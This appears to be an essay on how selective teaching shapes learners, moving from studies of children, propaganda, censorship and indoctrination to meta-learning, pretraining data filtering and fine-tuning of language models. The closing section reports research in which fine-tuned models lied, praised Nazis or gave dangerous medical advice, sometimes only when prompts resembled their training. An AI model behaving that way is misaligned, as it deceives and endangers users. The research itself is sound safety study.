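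Children also make allowances for a teacher's ignorance. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon), 34 preschoolers rated a teacher who showed little more kindly if she had shown everything she knew. They gave lower ratings the more a teacher left out, regardless of whether the omitted functions were dull or interesting. Adults in similar work did consider how interesting the functions were. A teacher's ignorance affects whether she is to blame, but the learner is missing the same information either way.

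### Passing on only genuine studies

Choosing which evidence to share can also mislead people who correctly weigh everything they receive. In 1954, the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to find out how much this tactic, which they call selective sharing, could achieve alone.

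In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but at first nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. Each scientist repeatedly tests whichever treatment they currently prefer, shares the results with some colleagues, and updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubtful about B and run no tests, but follow the results of a few scientists. A propagandist sees every result and forwards only those that favour A to the policy makers. The propagandist doesn't fabricate results or influence the scientists.

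Weatherall and colleagues found that under many settings the scientists reached a correct consensus while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only a little behind the scientists. These results are averages that exclude the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong treatment.

One of their settings, with 20 scientists, ten trials per study, and a success rate of 55% for B, shows why the tactic succeeds. If all the scientists are testing B, about 26% of their studies will still have fewer than five successes by chance. The propagandist can then forward around five studies each round, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes. A policy maker who follows ten scientists hears of about ten more successes than failures from them. Adding the propagandist's studies turns this into about six more failures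 than successes, which cuts the odds on B to about a third of their previous value each round. To move towards the truth on average, the policy maker would have to follow at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

Part of the damage comes from repetition, because the policy maker has already seen some of the forwarded studies. If the policy maker removes the duplicates, following nine scientists is enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the model without repeats and found that the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern was much the same.

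Larger studies are a better defence than more studies. With 100 trials each, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 trials each, fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding scientists does not generally help policy makers who follow a fixed number of them, because it also gives the propagandist more results that are misleading by chance to choose from. An industry that runs its own honest trials and publishes selectively benefits from small studies. If it splits 1,000 trials of B into one-trial studies, it can expect about 450 failures to publish, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly give it no result it wants to publish.

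The selection need not be malicious. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist were slower to accept the better treatment.

The policy makers in the model never consider how a study reached them. Suppose they received five unfavourable studies, and knew that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable study and that the round had 20 studies in total. They should expect about five unfavourable studies if B is better, and about ten if B is worse, with a success rate of 45%. A count of five is about 15 times as likely if B is better, so the propagandist's own mailing is evidence for the truth. The policy makers can do this calculation only if somebody outside the industry keeps a list of the studies.

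A judge can sometimes detect selection without seeing the missing items, because unselected data are rarely unanimous. If B succeeds 55% of the time, the chance that 20 ten-trial studies all show at least five successes is about 1 in 430. A reader who receives 20 such studies should suspect that somebody has removed the others. This inference depends on the assumed success rate, since a much better treatment would produce unanimous results without any selection.

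### False answers from a helpful teacher

Peltola and colleagues describe a teacher who gives false answers to get a learner to the truth sooner, whereas the propagandist misleads people with true results. The learner is looking for the best of many options, and each yes or no from the teacher affects which one it asks about next. In one example, the learner first asks about a poor option. A teacher who simply reports the facts will almost certainly say no, but one who plans ahead says yes, because that makes the learner more likely to try options near the best one next.

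In a simulation of this, a program searched for a target word among 100 words by asking a teacher which were relevant, and repeated the search 100 times. The program did better when the teacher planned its answers to steer the search, even if the program took those answers at face value. It did better still when it allowed for the planning, because it could work out what the teacher was steering it towards. For example, if there are only two options and the learner knows that the teacher will say yes to the better one and no to the other, a single answer identifies the better option. A learner who treats answers as noisy reports has to ask about both several times.

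When the teacher simply reported the facts, the program that expected the teacher to plan did markedly worse than the one that did not. The best protection was a program that considered both possibilities and estimated the teacher's type from the answers. It did about as well with each teacher as a program that knew the type from the start. When ten students and researchers played the teacher's part, their searches went better with this program than with the one that took every answer literally, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

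The false yes deceives a learner only if the learner takes it literally. A learner who takes it to mean "you are getting warmer" has understood the teacher, but one who records it as a fact about that option has a false record, even if the search ends in the right place. An inspector who checked only whether each statement was true would reject this teacher and approve the tobacco pamphlet.

### Separating withholding from ordinary selection

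Every curriculum leaves out nearly everything, and most of what it omits, like the points the threshold teacher left out, would not affect what anyone concludes. Bass and colleagues mention a study in which children judged how to teach a toy with 20 buttons, only three of which worked. If the learner already expected most buttons to do nothing, the children preferred a teacher who showed just the three working buttons to one who went through all 20.

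A judge should first ask whether the omitted item would change the learner's conclusion. The answer can differ between two learners in the same lesson. A naive user modelling house prices would add the hidden area figures to the model if they saw them, so hiding the figures is withholding. A user who understands collinearity would still keep only one of the collinear variables, so for them hiding the figures only simplifies the display. If the judge can obtain the omitted material and show it to the learner, it is best to start with the items that fit the lesson least well, because a random sample may miss the few that matter. Otherwise, the judge can ask the teacher what rule it used to select items and how many it left out.

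A teacher may not yet have presented an item that would change the learner's conclusion. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the magic eggs, the more successful group saw only cases about stripes in the first half. The cases about spots, which would have changed their rule, came in the second half, and this delay helped them learn. A judge who inspected only the first half would have called the omission withholding, so the whole course is the right thing to assess.

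But a plan to fill the gap later does little for a learner who leaves early. An evaluator can reasonably ask what proportion of learners reach the later material and whether it changes their conclusion. Until then, learners who trust the teacher may take the gap as evidence that there is nothing more to know. The teacher can easily prevent this by saying that the lesson is incomplete. In the toy experiment, an interruption was enough to suggest this to the children, and they explored more.

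Learners also need to know that somebody chose which data to show them, and preferably how. A general warning that some data are missing only makes the marble learner suspicious. If it knows that the person shows matching pairs and discards the rest, it can correct for the selection exactly. Wording can matter too. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes an experiment in which children copied useless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than "this is how she always does it". The second phrase describes one person's habit, so it allows for other ways of doing the task.

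Finally, the judge should find out whether the learner can look for the missing data, and whether they do. A state that blocks foreign news sites makes looking difficult or impossible, and a policy maker with time to follow only three scientists is almost as limited. Learners may not look even when they easily can. The taught children in the museum were holding the toy and had been invited to explore it, but the lesson had given them a reason not to bother.

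The house-price assistant could meet several of these conditions by telling the user in one sentence that it has shown one of three nearly identical area figures and that the other two are in the file. The user would then know the selection rule and where to find the other figures. A naive user who opened the file would probably still add both columns and end up with a worse model, because they wouldn't know why it was better to leave them out.

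## Finding out whether missing information has become a lasting bias

A judge can test whether missing information has become a lasting bias by giving the person that information and watching what they do with it. A house-price user who finds the hidden columns after the lesson will probably react to them, for better or worse. Someone who has spent years with selected information may not react, either because they have stopped looking for anything else or because they dismiss what they find. The selection has then become part of the person's internal state and can affect their conclusions long after whoever selected the information has gone.

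### Making the information available, then paying people to read it

Suppose three people each think there is a 20% chance that a factory is polluting a river. A newspaper they have never been able to get reports that it is. The newspaper would have an 80% chance of publishing such a report if the factory were polluting and a 20% chance if it were not.

The first person reads the report, takes it at face value, and now thinks there is a 50% chance that the factory is polluting the river. The second reads it too, but thinks there is a 90% chance that this newspaper would print such a story whatever the facts. This person gives the report a probability of 0.98 if the factory is polluting the river and 0.92 if it isn't, so their belief rises only to 21%. The third would reason like the first but never reads the report.

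| | Belief at the start | After the newspaper becomes available | After payment to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the information | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Discounts the source | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Does not look | 20% | 20% | 50% |

A survey at the start can't distinguish these people. Giving them access alone identifies the first person, and paying them to read distinguishes the second from the third. If the payments stop, the judge can see whether the third person keeps reading. One person may have both problems, because someone who expects nothing from a newspaper has little reason to open it.

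Discounting a source can be right. If the newspaper prints such stories regardless of the facts, the second person has good reason to ignore it. The judge therefore needs to know how reliable the source is before blaming a teacher for the person's distrust.

### Free access to blocked news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, carried out both steps with students in Beijing, where the state blocks many foreign news sites. Their 2018 draft gives the detailed figures. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities and set aside 331 who already had a tool for getting round the block. They gave about two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast and reliable one. About two-thirds of the students, both with and without the tool, were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news. The tool's server recorded visits to foreign sites,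 so the researchers did not have to rely on what students said they had read.

Access alone had almost no effect on news reading. Only 55% of the students given the tool without encouragement activated it. The others probably hadn't just missed the offer, since 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. The regular users of the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

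More than 99% of the students knew about internet censorship in China, so they knew that somebody was selecting their news. The marble learner could correct for selection once it knew the rule, but these students knew only that some news was missing, and most apparently did not think it was worth looking for.

For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters about which foreign news sites existed and how differently they covered sensitive events. Students hardly responded. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool now read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

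The payments ended in March 2016, but the reading continued until the study finished in April 2017. Over that period, students with access and encouragement read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than students with access alone, counting anyone who never activated the tool as zero. This is a small difference, but the newspaper's paying US subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its website. The students also read more when there was more to learn. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, their reading was 157% above its average.

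So quiz payments of no more than $10 per student had changed the students' habit of seeking evidence. Telling them where to look had achieved little until the researchers also paid them to read, although Yang later told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look."

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated foreign news. A student who expects a foreign newspaper to add nothing will not read it, and so never finds out whether that expectation is wrong. Students given both access and encouragement later valued and trusted foreign outlets more, and trusted domestic ones less, which suggests that they also changed how much weight they gave each. Students given encouragement without access showed no such change, so the researchers' apparent approval of foreign news probably did not cause it. But the students who kept reading foreign news could also have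 done so out of habit, or because they had got past the initial effort of trying something unfamiliar.

The reading also changed political beliefs. Students with access and encouragement answered 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven, about recent events that the domestic media had not covered, but did no better on those it had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale than that of students who had not read foreign news. Students who began with more favourable views of the government changed more. We would expect them to have changed less if they had learned to dismiss foreign criticism, although Chen and Yang advise caution about these subgroup comparisons.

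Fear might have made the survey answers unreliable, so the researchers checked for it at the start. When they asked directly, 68.9% of students said they did not completely trust the central government. A method that hid each person's answer produced an estimate of 69.7%.

New information did not always make the students more accurate. Those with access and encouragement predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points lower than they would have predicted otherwise. It ended at 3,307, so their prediction was 261 points too low, while the one they would otherwise have made was only about 56 points too high. A judge who supplies missing information should therefore check both whether people respond to it and whether they end up closer to the truth.

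SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, concludes that censorship suppresses the demand for sensitive information. Chen and Yang's experiment shows that demand was low and that encouragement could raise it. It doesn't show that censorship had lowered demand, because it had no comparison group that had grown up without censorship. Chen and Yang suggest that temporary encouragement might have a lasting effect on news reading in uncensored societies too.

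The sample also limits what we can conclude. Most of the students attended one of China's most elite universities, and 24.1% of the original participants did not complete the final survey, though dropout rates were similar across groups. Other people might need more encouragement or react differently to what they read.

News did not spread far beyond the students who read it. A student who learned about an event had roughly a 12% chance of passing it on to a roommate without access. One reason may be that people who have never heard of an event do not know to ask about it. Chen and Yang calculated that if every student had free access, the share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. Encouraging everyone as well would add another 30 points. So if a teacher has left something out, it may not be enough for a few pupils to find it.

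People may look harder for information when they notice that they have suddenly lost access to it. Chen and Yang describe work by Hobbs and Roberts on China's unexpected blocking of Instagram in 2014. The block led many users to get tools for bypassing it, and many then visited other blocked sites for the first time. People get no such prompt when information has been missing for as long as they can remember.

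Outside information can also improve people's views of their own government or country. Chen and Yang cite a study by Kern and Hainmueller in which access to West German television made East Germans more supportive of the East German regime. They also cite Huang and Yeh's finding that selected foreign articles about other societies may, in the short run, improve Chinese readers' attitudes towards China. Someone whose views change in an unexpected direction may still be responding to the evidence, so a judge should not decide in advance what an open-minded reader would conclude.

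### A new politics textbook

To measure the effect of a particular kind of teaching, researchers need to compare people who were taught differently but were otherwise alike. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, made such a comparison using China's introduction of new high-school politics textbooks. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' views. Provinces adopted the books in different years between 2004 and 2010. In each province, all students who entered high school in the adoption year or later used the new books, while students one year ahead kept the old ones.

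Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. Suppose a province changed its textbooks between two neighbouring cohorts, and trust in officials rose by 0.3 points from the first cohort to the second. If trust rose by 0.1 points between the same cohorts in provinces that did not change their textbooks between them, the estimated effect of the textbooks would be 0.2 points. This method removes stable differences between provinces and nationwide changes that affected a whole cohort. An event in one province could still distort the result, but only if it affected students who started school a year apart very differently.

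Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These effects were mostly 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. The new books made no measurable difference to trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations or people in general, so they had not simply made students more trusting.

Other aims of the reform failed. The books had no statistically significant effect on national or ethnic identity, and attitudes to the environment moved slightly away from what the government wanted. Political activity hardly changed either. For the median survey question, the new books persuaded only about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view or behaved as it wished. Cantoni and colleagues also cite Fouka's evidence that policies meant to assimilate German-Americans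 in the early twentieth century backfired.

This study separates schooling from the rest of the environment better than the Beijing experiment or the German study below. About 94% of the students picked out the cover of the textbook they should have had, and they reported no significant difference in how teachers taught. The main weakness is the response rate of 18.6%, so the researchers went to the dormitories and surveyed 347 students who had not answered the first time. The direction of the effect matched in 8 of 12 groups of questions. If the directions were random and independent, at least eight would match about 19% of the time, so this count alone is weak support. But the results on governance and markets were also similar in size.

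The survey shows that beliefs changed, but some of the changes may have been reasonable responses to new facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and local congresses. A student who learns this and then rates China as more democratic may be weighing evidence in the same way as before. Greater trust in officials could lead students to give more weight to what officials say later, but the survey did not test this.

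No one gave these students the missing arguments and observed how they responded, so the study can't show whether their changed beliefs would persist after direct exposure to those arguments. The nearest evidence is that the books' effects were not significantly different for students who followed foreign media, but those students had chosen to do so and may have differed from the others in many ways. The effects were also not confined to the youngest students, who had left school most recently, so some of the changed beliefs lasted into university.

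### Germans who grew up under Nazi rule

Another group of people, Germans indoctrinated under the Nazis, later had access to the information they had been missing. In *Taught to hate*, Voigtländer and Voth ask whether radical indoctrination can last for life even when people afterwards live in a pluralistic democracy. They investigated this in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), using answers from 5,300 people in the German General Social Surveys of 1996 and 2006. They restricted the sample to people whose parents and grandparents were German.

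The surveys asked seven questions about Jews, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth called respondents committed antisemites if they gave a strongly antisemitic answer, 6 or 7, to all three questions asked only about Jews. One of these was whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after. Allowing for differences such as education, they were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, of whom 3.6% did. The gap was 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth compared them only with others born before 1950. Ageing alone is unlikely to explain the result, because this group stands out from both older and younger people.

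People born in the 1920s also had more negative views of Jews on average, but the share of committed antisemites among the men was not unusually high. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many young fanatics joined military units with very high casualties. In places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men born in the 1920s had survived to answer the surveys. A judge who tests only the remaining learners can similarly underestimate the bias, for example if the most affected pupils have dropped out.

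The surveys show that a difference between generations lasted for more than half a century. Extreme antisemitism was about a third as common among people born after 1950 as among those born in the 1930s. But the surveys can't show how many individuals recovered. The study has no comparable survey from 1945, so we don't know how many people born in the 1930s held antisemitic beliefs as children. Many may have given them up.

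The effect was stronger in places with a history of antisemitism. Where antisemitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, people born in the 1930s were an estimated 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where those parties had won 10% of the vote, the estimated gap was about 8 points. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

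That would be a change, or at least a difference, in how people weigh evidence. But the children in these places may also have heard the same message more often from relatives and neighbours. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) report evidence in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* that parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children. A child who heard more antisemitic statements would have become more prejudiced even if they weighed each one the same way as children elsewhere.

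It is also hard to isolate the effect of schooling. Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its young people became. They infer that schooling was probably the most effective channel for indoctrination. But the Hitler Youth, the regime's compulsory youth organisation, reached children throughout the country just as schools did, so comparing towns can't separate their effects. The youngest members of the 1930s cohort were six when the war ended and had spent little or no time at school under the Nazis.

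The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic* quotes Voth as saying that a totalitarian upbringing influences "the way their mind works". The surveys measured people's opinions of Jews but didn't record what people had read since 1945 or how they judged it, so the results can't distinguish someone who avoided the evidence from someone who saw it and dismissed it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have had to give people from different cohorts the same new evidence, check that they had read it, and compare how far their opinions moved.

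## Teaching machines that learn to learn

Researchers can train two copies of a program on different material, give both the same new evidence, and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions differ consistently over repeated runs, the difference in training must be the cause.

### Starting weights as a bias

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Ordinary training begins with random weights and, after each example, adjusts them slightly to improve the network's output for that example. With only a few examples, many sets of weights fit them equally well, and training usually stops at one near the starting weights. The starting weights therefore work as an inductive bias.

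Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in 2017. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, describe one round of the procedure:

1. Pick a task and take two sets of examples from it, one for training and one for testing.
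2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training examples in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test examples.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy, trained in the same way, would make smaller errors.

The next round uses another task and a new copy. Over $M$ tasks, the procedure looks for the starting weights $\theta_0$ that minimise

$$F(\theta_0)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(\text{Alg}(D_i^{\text{train}},\theta_0),\,D_i^{\text{test}}\big).$$

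Here Alg is ordinary training from $\theta_0$ on the examples of task $i$, and $L$ is the error of the resulting network on that task's test examples. The formula does not measure how well the network does before it trains on a task.

Suppose each task is to estimate the price of lunch in a different town. The learner has a single weight, its current estimate, and each training step moves that estimate halfway to the true price. The prices in three towns are 8, 10 and 12. A learner that starts at 0 reaches 4, 5 and 6 after one step, with an average squared error of about 25.7. One that starts at 10 reaches 9, 10 and 11, with an error of about 0.7. The best start is the average price, although a learner that starts there has no information about any particular new town.

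MAML needs all its tasks at the outset. In an online version called follow-the-meta-leader, which Finn and colleagues published in 2019, tasks arrive one at a time. The learner keeps every task it has received. After each new one, it looks for the starting weights that would have worked best on average over all the tasks so far:

$$\theta_0^{(t)}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} L\big(\text{Alg}(D_k^{\text{train}},\theta),\,D_k^{\text{test}}\big).$$

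If lunch prices of 12, 8 and 16 arrive in that order, the learner's starting point is 12, then 10, then 12. Because the formula gives every past task equal weight, the order of the tasks affects how quickly the learner gets a good starting point but not where it finishes, provided it finds the exact minimum each time. In the magic-egg experiment, by contrast, people who saw the same examples in a different order ended with different rules. The order may also affect where a real network finishes, since training does not always find the exact minimum.

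### Choosing fifty sine curves

Çelikok and colleagues used a follow-the-meta-leader learner as the second test of their framework. Each task was to learn a different sine curve from a few points. This is a good test of bias because a learner can infer little about a curve from a few points unless it already expects a certain shape.

Suppose all the curves have the form $y=a\sin x+b\cos x$, and the learner sees the points $(0, 1)$ and $(\pi/2, 2)$. A learner with the right bias can work out that $b=1$ and $a=2$, and so predicts $-1$ at $x=\pi$. A learner that prefers straight lines also fits both points perfectly, but predicts 3.

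The researchers generated 100 tasks, ran MAML on all of them, and took the resulting starting weights as the target, $\theta_0^*$. A new learner then received 50 of these tasks, one at a time. The teacher's only tutoring action was to pick, at each step, the task that would bring the learner's starting weights closest to $\theta_0^*$.

To compare tasks, the teacher used a formula from earlier work on machine teaching by Liu and colleagues. If a task would move the weights by a step of size $s$ against the gradient $g$, the new squared distance from the target is

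$$\|\theta_0-\theta_0^*\|^2+s^2\|g\|^2-2s\,\langle\theta_0-\theta_0^*,\,g\rangle.$$

The second term is the task's "difficulty", which measures how far the task would move the weights in any direction. The third is its "usefulness", which measures how far it would move them towards the target. Suppose there are two weights, currently at $(3,4)$, with a target of $(0,0)$, and $s$ is 0.1. A task with gradient $(6,8)$ moves the weights to $(2.4,3.2)$ and cuts the distance from 5 to 4. A task with gradient $(30,-10)$ is equally useful but moves them to $(0,5)$, where the distance is still 5 because the larger step goes too far sideways.

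Çelikok and colleagues tested the learner on an unseen sine curve after giving it two examples, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. On average, the error fell faster when the teacher chose the tasks than when the learner received random ones.

The teacher needed the good weights in advance, and getting them meant training on all 100 tasks. The saving therefore counts only the tasks the learner sees, not those used to get the teacher's weights. A teacher that already has the weights could also copy them into the learner. The 2020 version of the paper assumes in a footnote that this is impossible, for example because sending the weights would take too many resources. The comparison with random choice also doesn't show whether a simpler rule that doesn't use the target, such as picking tasks unlike the earlier ones, would have done as well.

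The experiment didn't include a manipulative teacher. The teacher's target came from the whole collection of tasks, so it was close to what the learner would have reached by itself from all 100 tasks. If we apply the manipulation level to the starting weights, a teacher that hit this target would score near zero.

The same procedure works just as well with a bad target. Suppose the lunch-price learner could visit five towns, with prices of 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16, but has time for only two. A teacher whose target is 10 can show it the towns at 8 and 12, and a teacher whose target is 14 can show it the towns at 12 and 16. In a new town where lunch costs 6, the first teacher's learner estimates 8 after one step, while the second's estimates 10, which is twice as far off. Both teachers used only genuine tasks, but the second could reach its target only by leaving some out, because a learner shown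 all five towns would start from 10 whatever the order.

This harmful teacher changes the learner's bias, whereas manipulative teaching is usually described as leaving it unchanged. Choosing a meta-learner's data also changes its biases. A judge therefore has to ask which bias the tasks produced and how well it suits future tasks.

### Giving a network a chosen bias

The target in the sine experiment was a set of weights, and it is hard to tell from weights what a learner will prefer. McCoy and Griffiths (*Nature Communications*, 2025) started from a bias they could state, a preference for simple rules when learning a language, and used tasks to give a network that bias.

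The languages were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One example contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths built such rules from a small stock of operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one. A probabilistic model combined the operations at random, with rules that used fewer operations being more common. This distribution was the bias they wanted to install. They sampled languages from it as the tasks for MAML.

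They then tested the network on 56 languages left out of this training. A standard network with the same design and way of learning each language, but without the trained bias, needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program with a similar built-in preference for simplicity to reach the same score. The network with the trained bias came close to the Bayesian program. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program took between a minute and seven days.

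The bias had small but specific effects on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With all the data and the largest networks, the scores barely differed, at 19.67 against 19.75. With one thirty-second of the data and a small network, the gap was wider, at 51.2 against 57.4. The wider gap makes sense because a bias matters most when data are scarce.

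The rules for the formal languages included repetition, and the network with the trained bias was usually better at English sentences with many nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The rules also included copying, and this network was more inclined to predict that a sentence would recur immediately. The researchers predicted both effects from these operations. On other points of grammar, which network did better varied with no clear pattern.

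In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network never acquired a Bayesian prior. A prior remains part of the calculation however long a learner studies the data, whereas starting weights only set where training begins.

Suppose the lunch-price learner starts with an estimate of 10 and arrives in a town where lunch usually costs 12, but the one café it sees charges 16. Each step moves its estimate halfway to 16. The estimate is 13 after one step, 14.5 after two, and almost 16 after ten, by which point the starting value has almost no influence. A Bayesian learner that gives its prior guess of 10 the same weight as the café's price also reaches 13, but it stays there until it sees another café.

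McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each small set of examples after 6 to 15 passes through it. When Well and colleagues let training continue, the network fitted its examples better but unseen strings worse. This happened in all 56 languages, most clearly in those with a large variety of valid strings. Other researchers have shown that stopping early can act like a prior in simple linear models, but Well and colleagues argue that the conditions for that result do not hold here.

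They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one test language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal run of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and always expected longer strings to end too early. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could handle any length.

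How much this matters depends on the later tasks. Only about one in five million strings in that language has more than 38 As, so someone who needed to process ordinary strings would probably never see the failure. But the network's predictions were also somewhat worse than the Bayesian program's over the language as a whole. Well and colleagues tested just one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths published, although they expect the others to behave similarly. The experiments still show that a teacher can produce a useful bias by choosing tasks. But a bias that consists of starting weights can fade with further training, and it may only approximate the rule the teacher had in mind.

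McCoy and Griffiths used the LSTM, an older type of network, because their method worked less well with transformers, the type behind most current language models. They distinguish their method from pretraining, in which developers train a network on a large body of general text before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Pretraining also changes a network's biases, but as a by-product of learning to predict text.

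### Leaving hazardous topics out of pretraining

A language model can take in information through training, which makes lasting changes to its weights, or through a prompt, the text a user gives it, which affects only the present response. The weights are therefore part of the model's internal state, while a document in the prompt is part of the data. A developer can withhold information from the weights or from the prompt, with different results.

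In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had filtered out documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

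On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a smaller dataset. The filtered models still had little of the knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of relevant biology text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo protections that developers add after pretraining.

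The missing text affected the models much more quickly when it was put in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could read the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They resemble the person in the polluted river example who has never been able to get the newspaper but takes its report at face value. Finding an answer in a passage is easier than using the passage to solve a new problem, so the test doesn't show that the models could reason well about the subject.

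O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. They could use neither the passage nor the knowledge they had from pretraining. This protection soon disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models. So a learner that does not respond to evidence may still be easy to change, and one that responds readily may have a knowledge gap that is hard to fill. None of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with helpful passages.

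O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the hazardous topics. This didn't suppress the knowledge any further, and additional training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering may work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but less well for general tendencies, which a model can show without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and got models that were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves were weak compared with others of the same size.

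This is withholding in the sense used for human learners, because the missing documents would have changed the models' answers. The researchers filtered them out to protect other people, and described the filter openly. They also point out that a company running such a model could let trusted users with a good reason to see the missing material look it up in a database, without making it part of the model.

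### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

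Betley and colleagues used two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same flawed code as before, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced the broad change in their tests. The researchers suggested that an assistant could provide flawed code on request without meaning harm, whereas providing it when nobody asked fits an assistant that does mean harm.

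The second control is similar to the re-paired objects in Smith and colleagues' study of toddlers, where the learners also had the same materials in a different arrangement and did not form the same general expectation. A judge who read only the code in the training answers could not have distinguished the harmful lesson from the control.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

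Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment again in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. But of 12 openly available models, only two, both very large, showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one. The models learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but was not measurably more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

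Early stopping may not remove the problem completely. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two affected models behaved much like its fully trained version despite early stopping. The other behaved about as well as its secure-code copy.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such hidden effects by changing test questions to resemble the training material. For example, they put an ordinary question inside a note about preparing class materials, or asked for the answer in a programming template.

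| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code and 80% helpful answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code and 10% helpful answers | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
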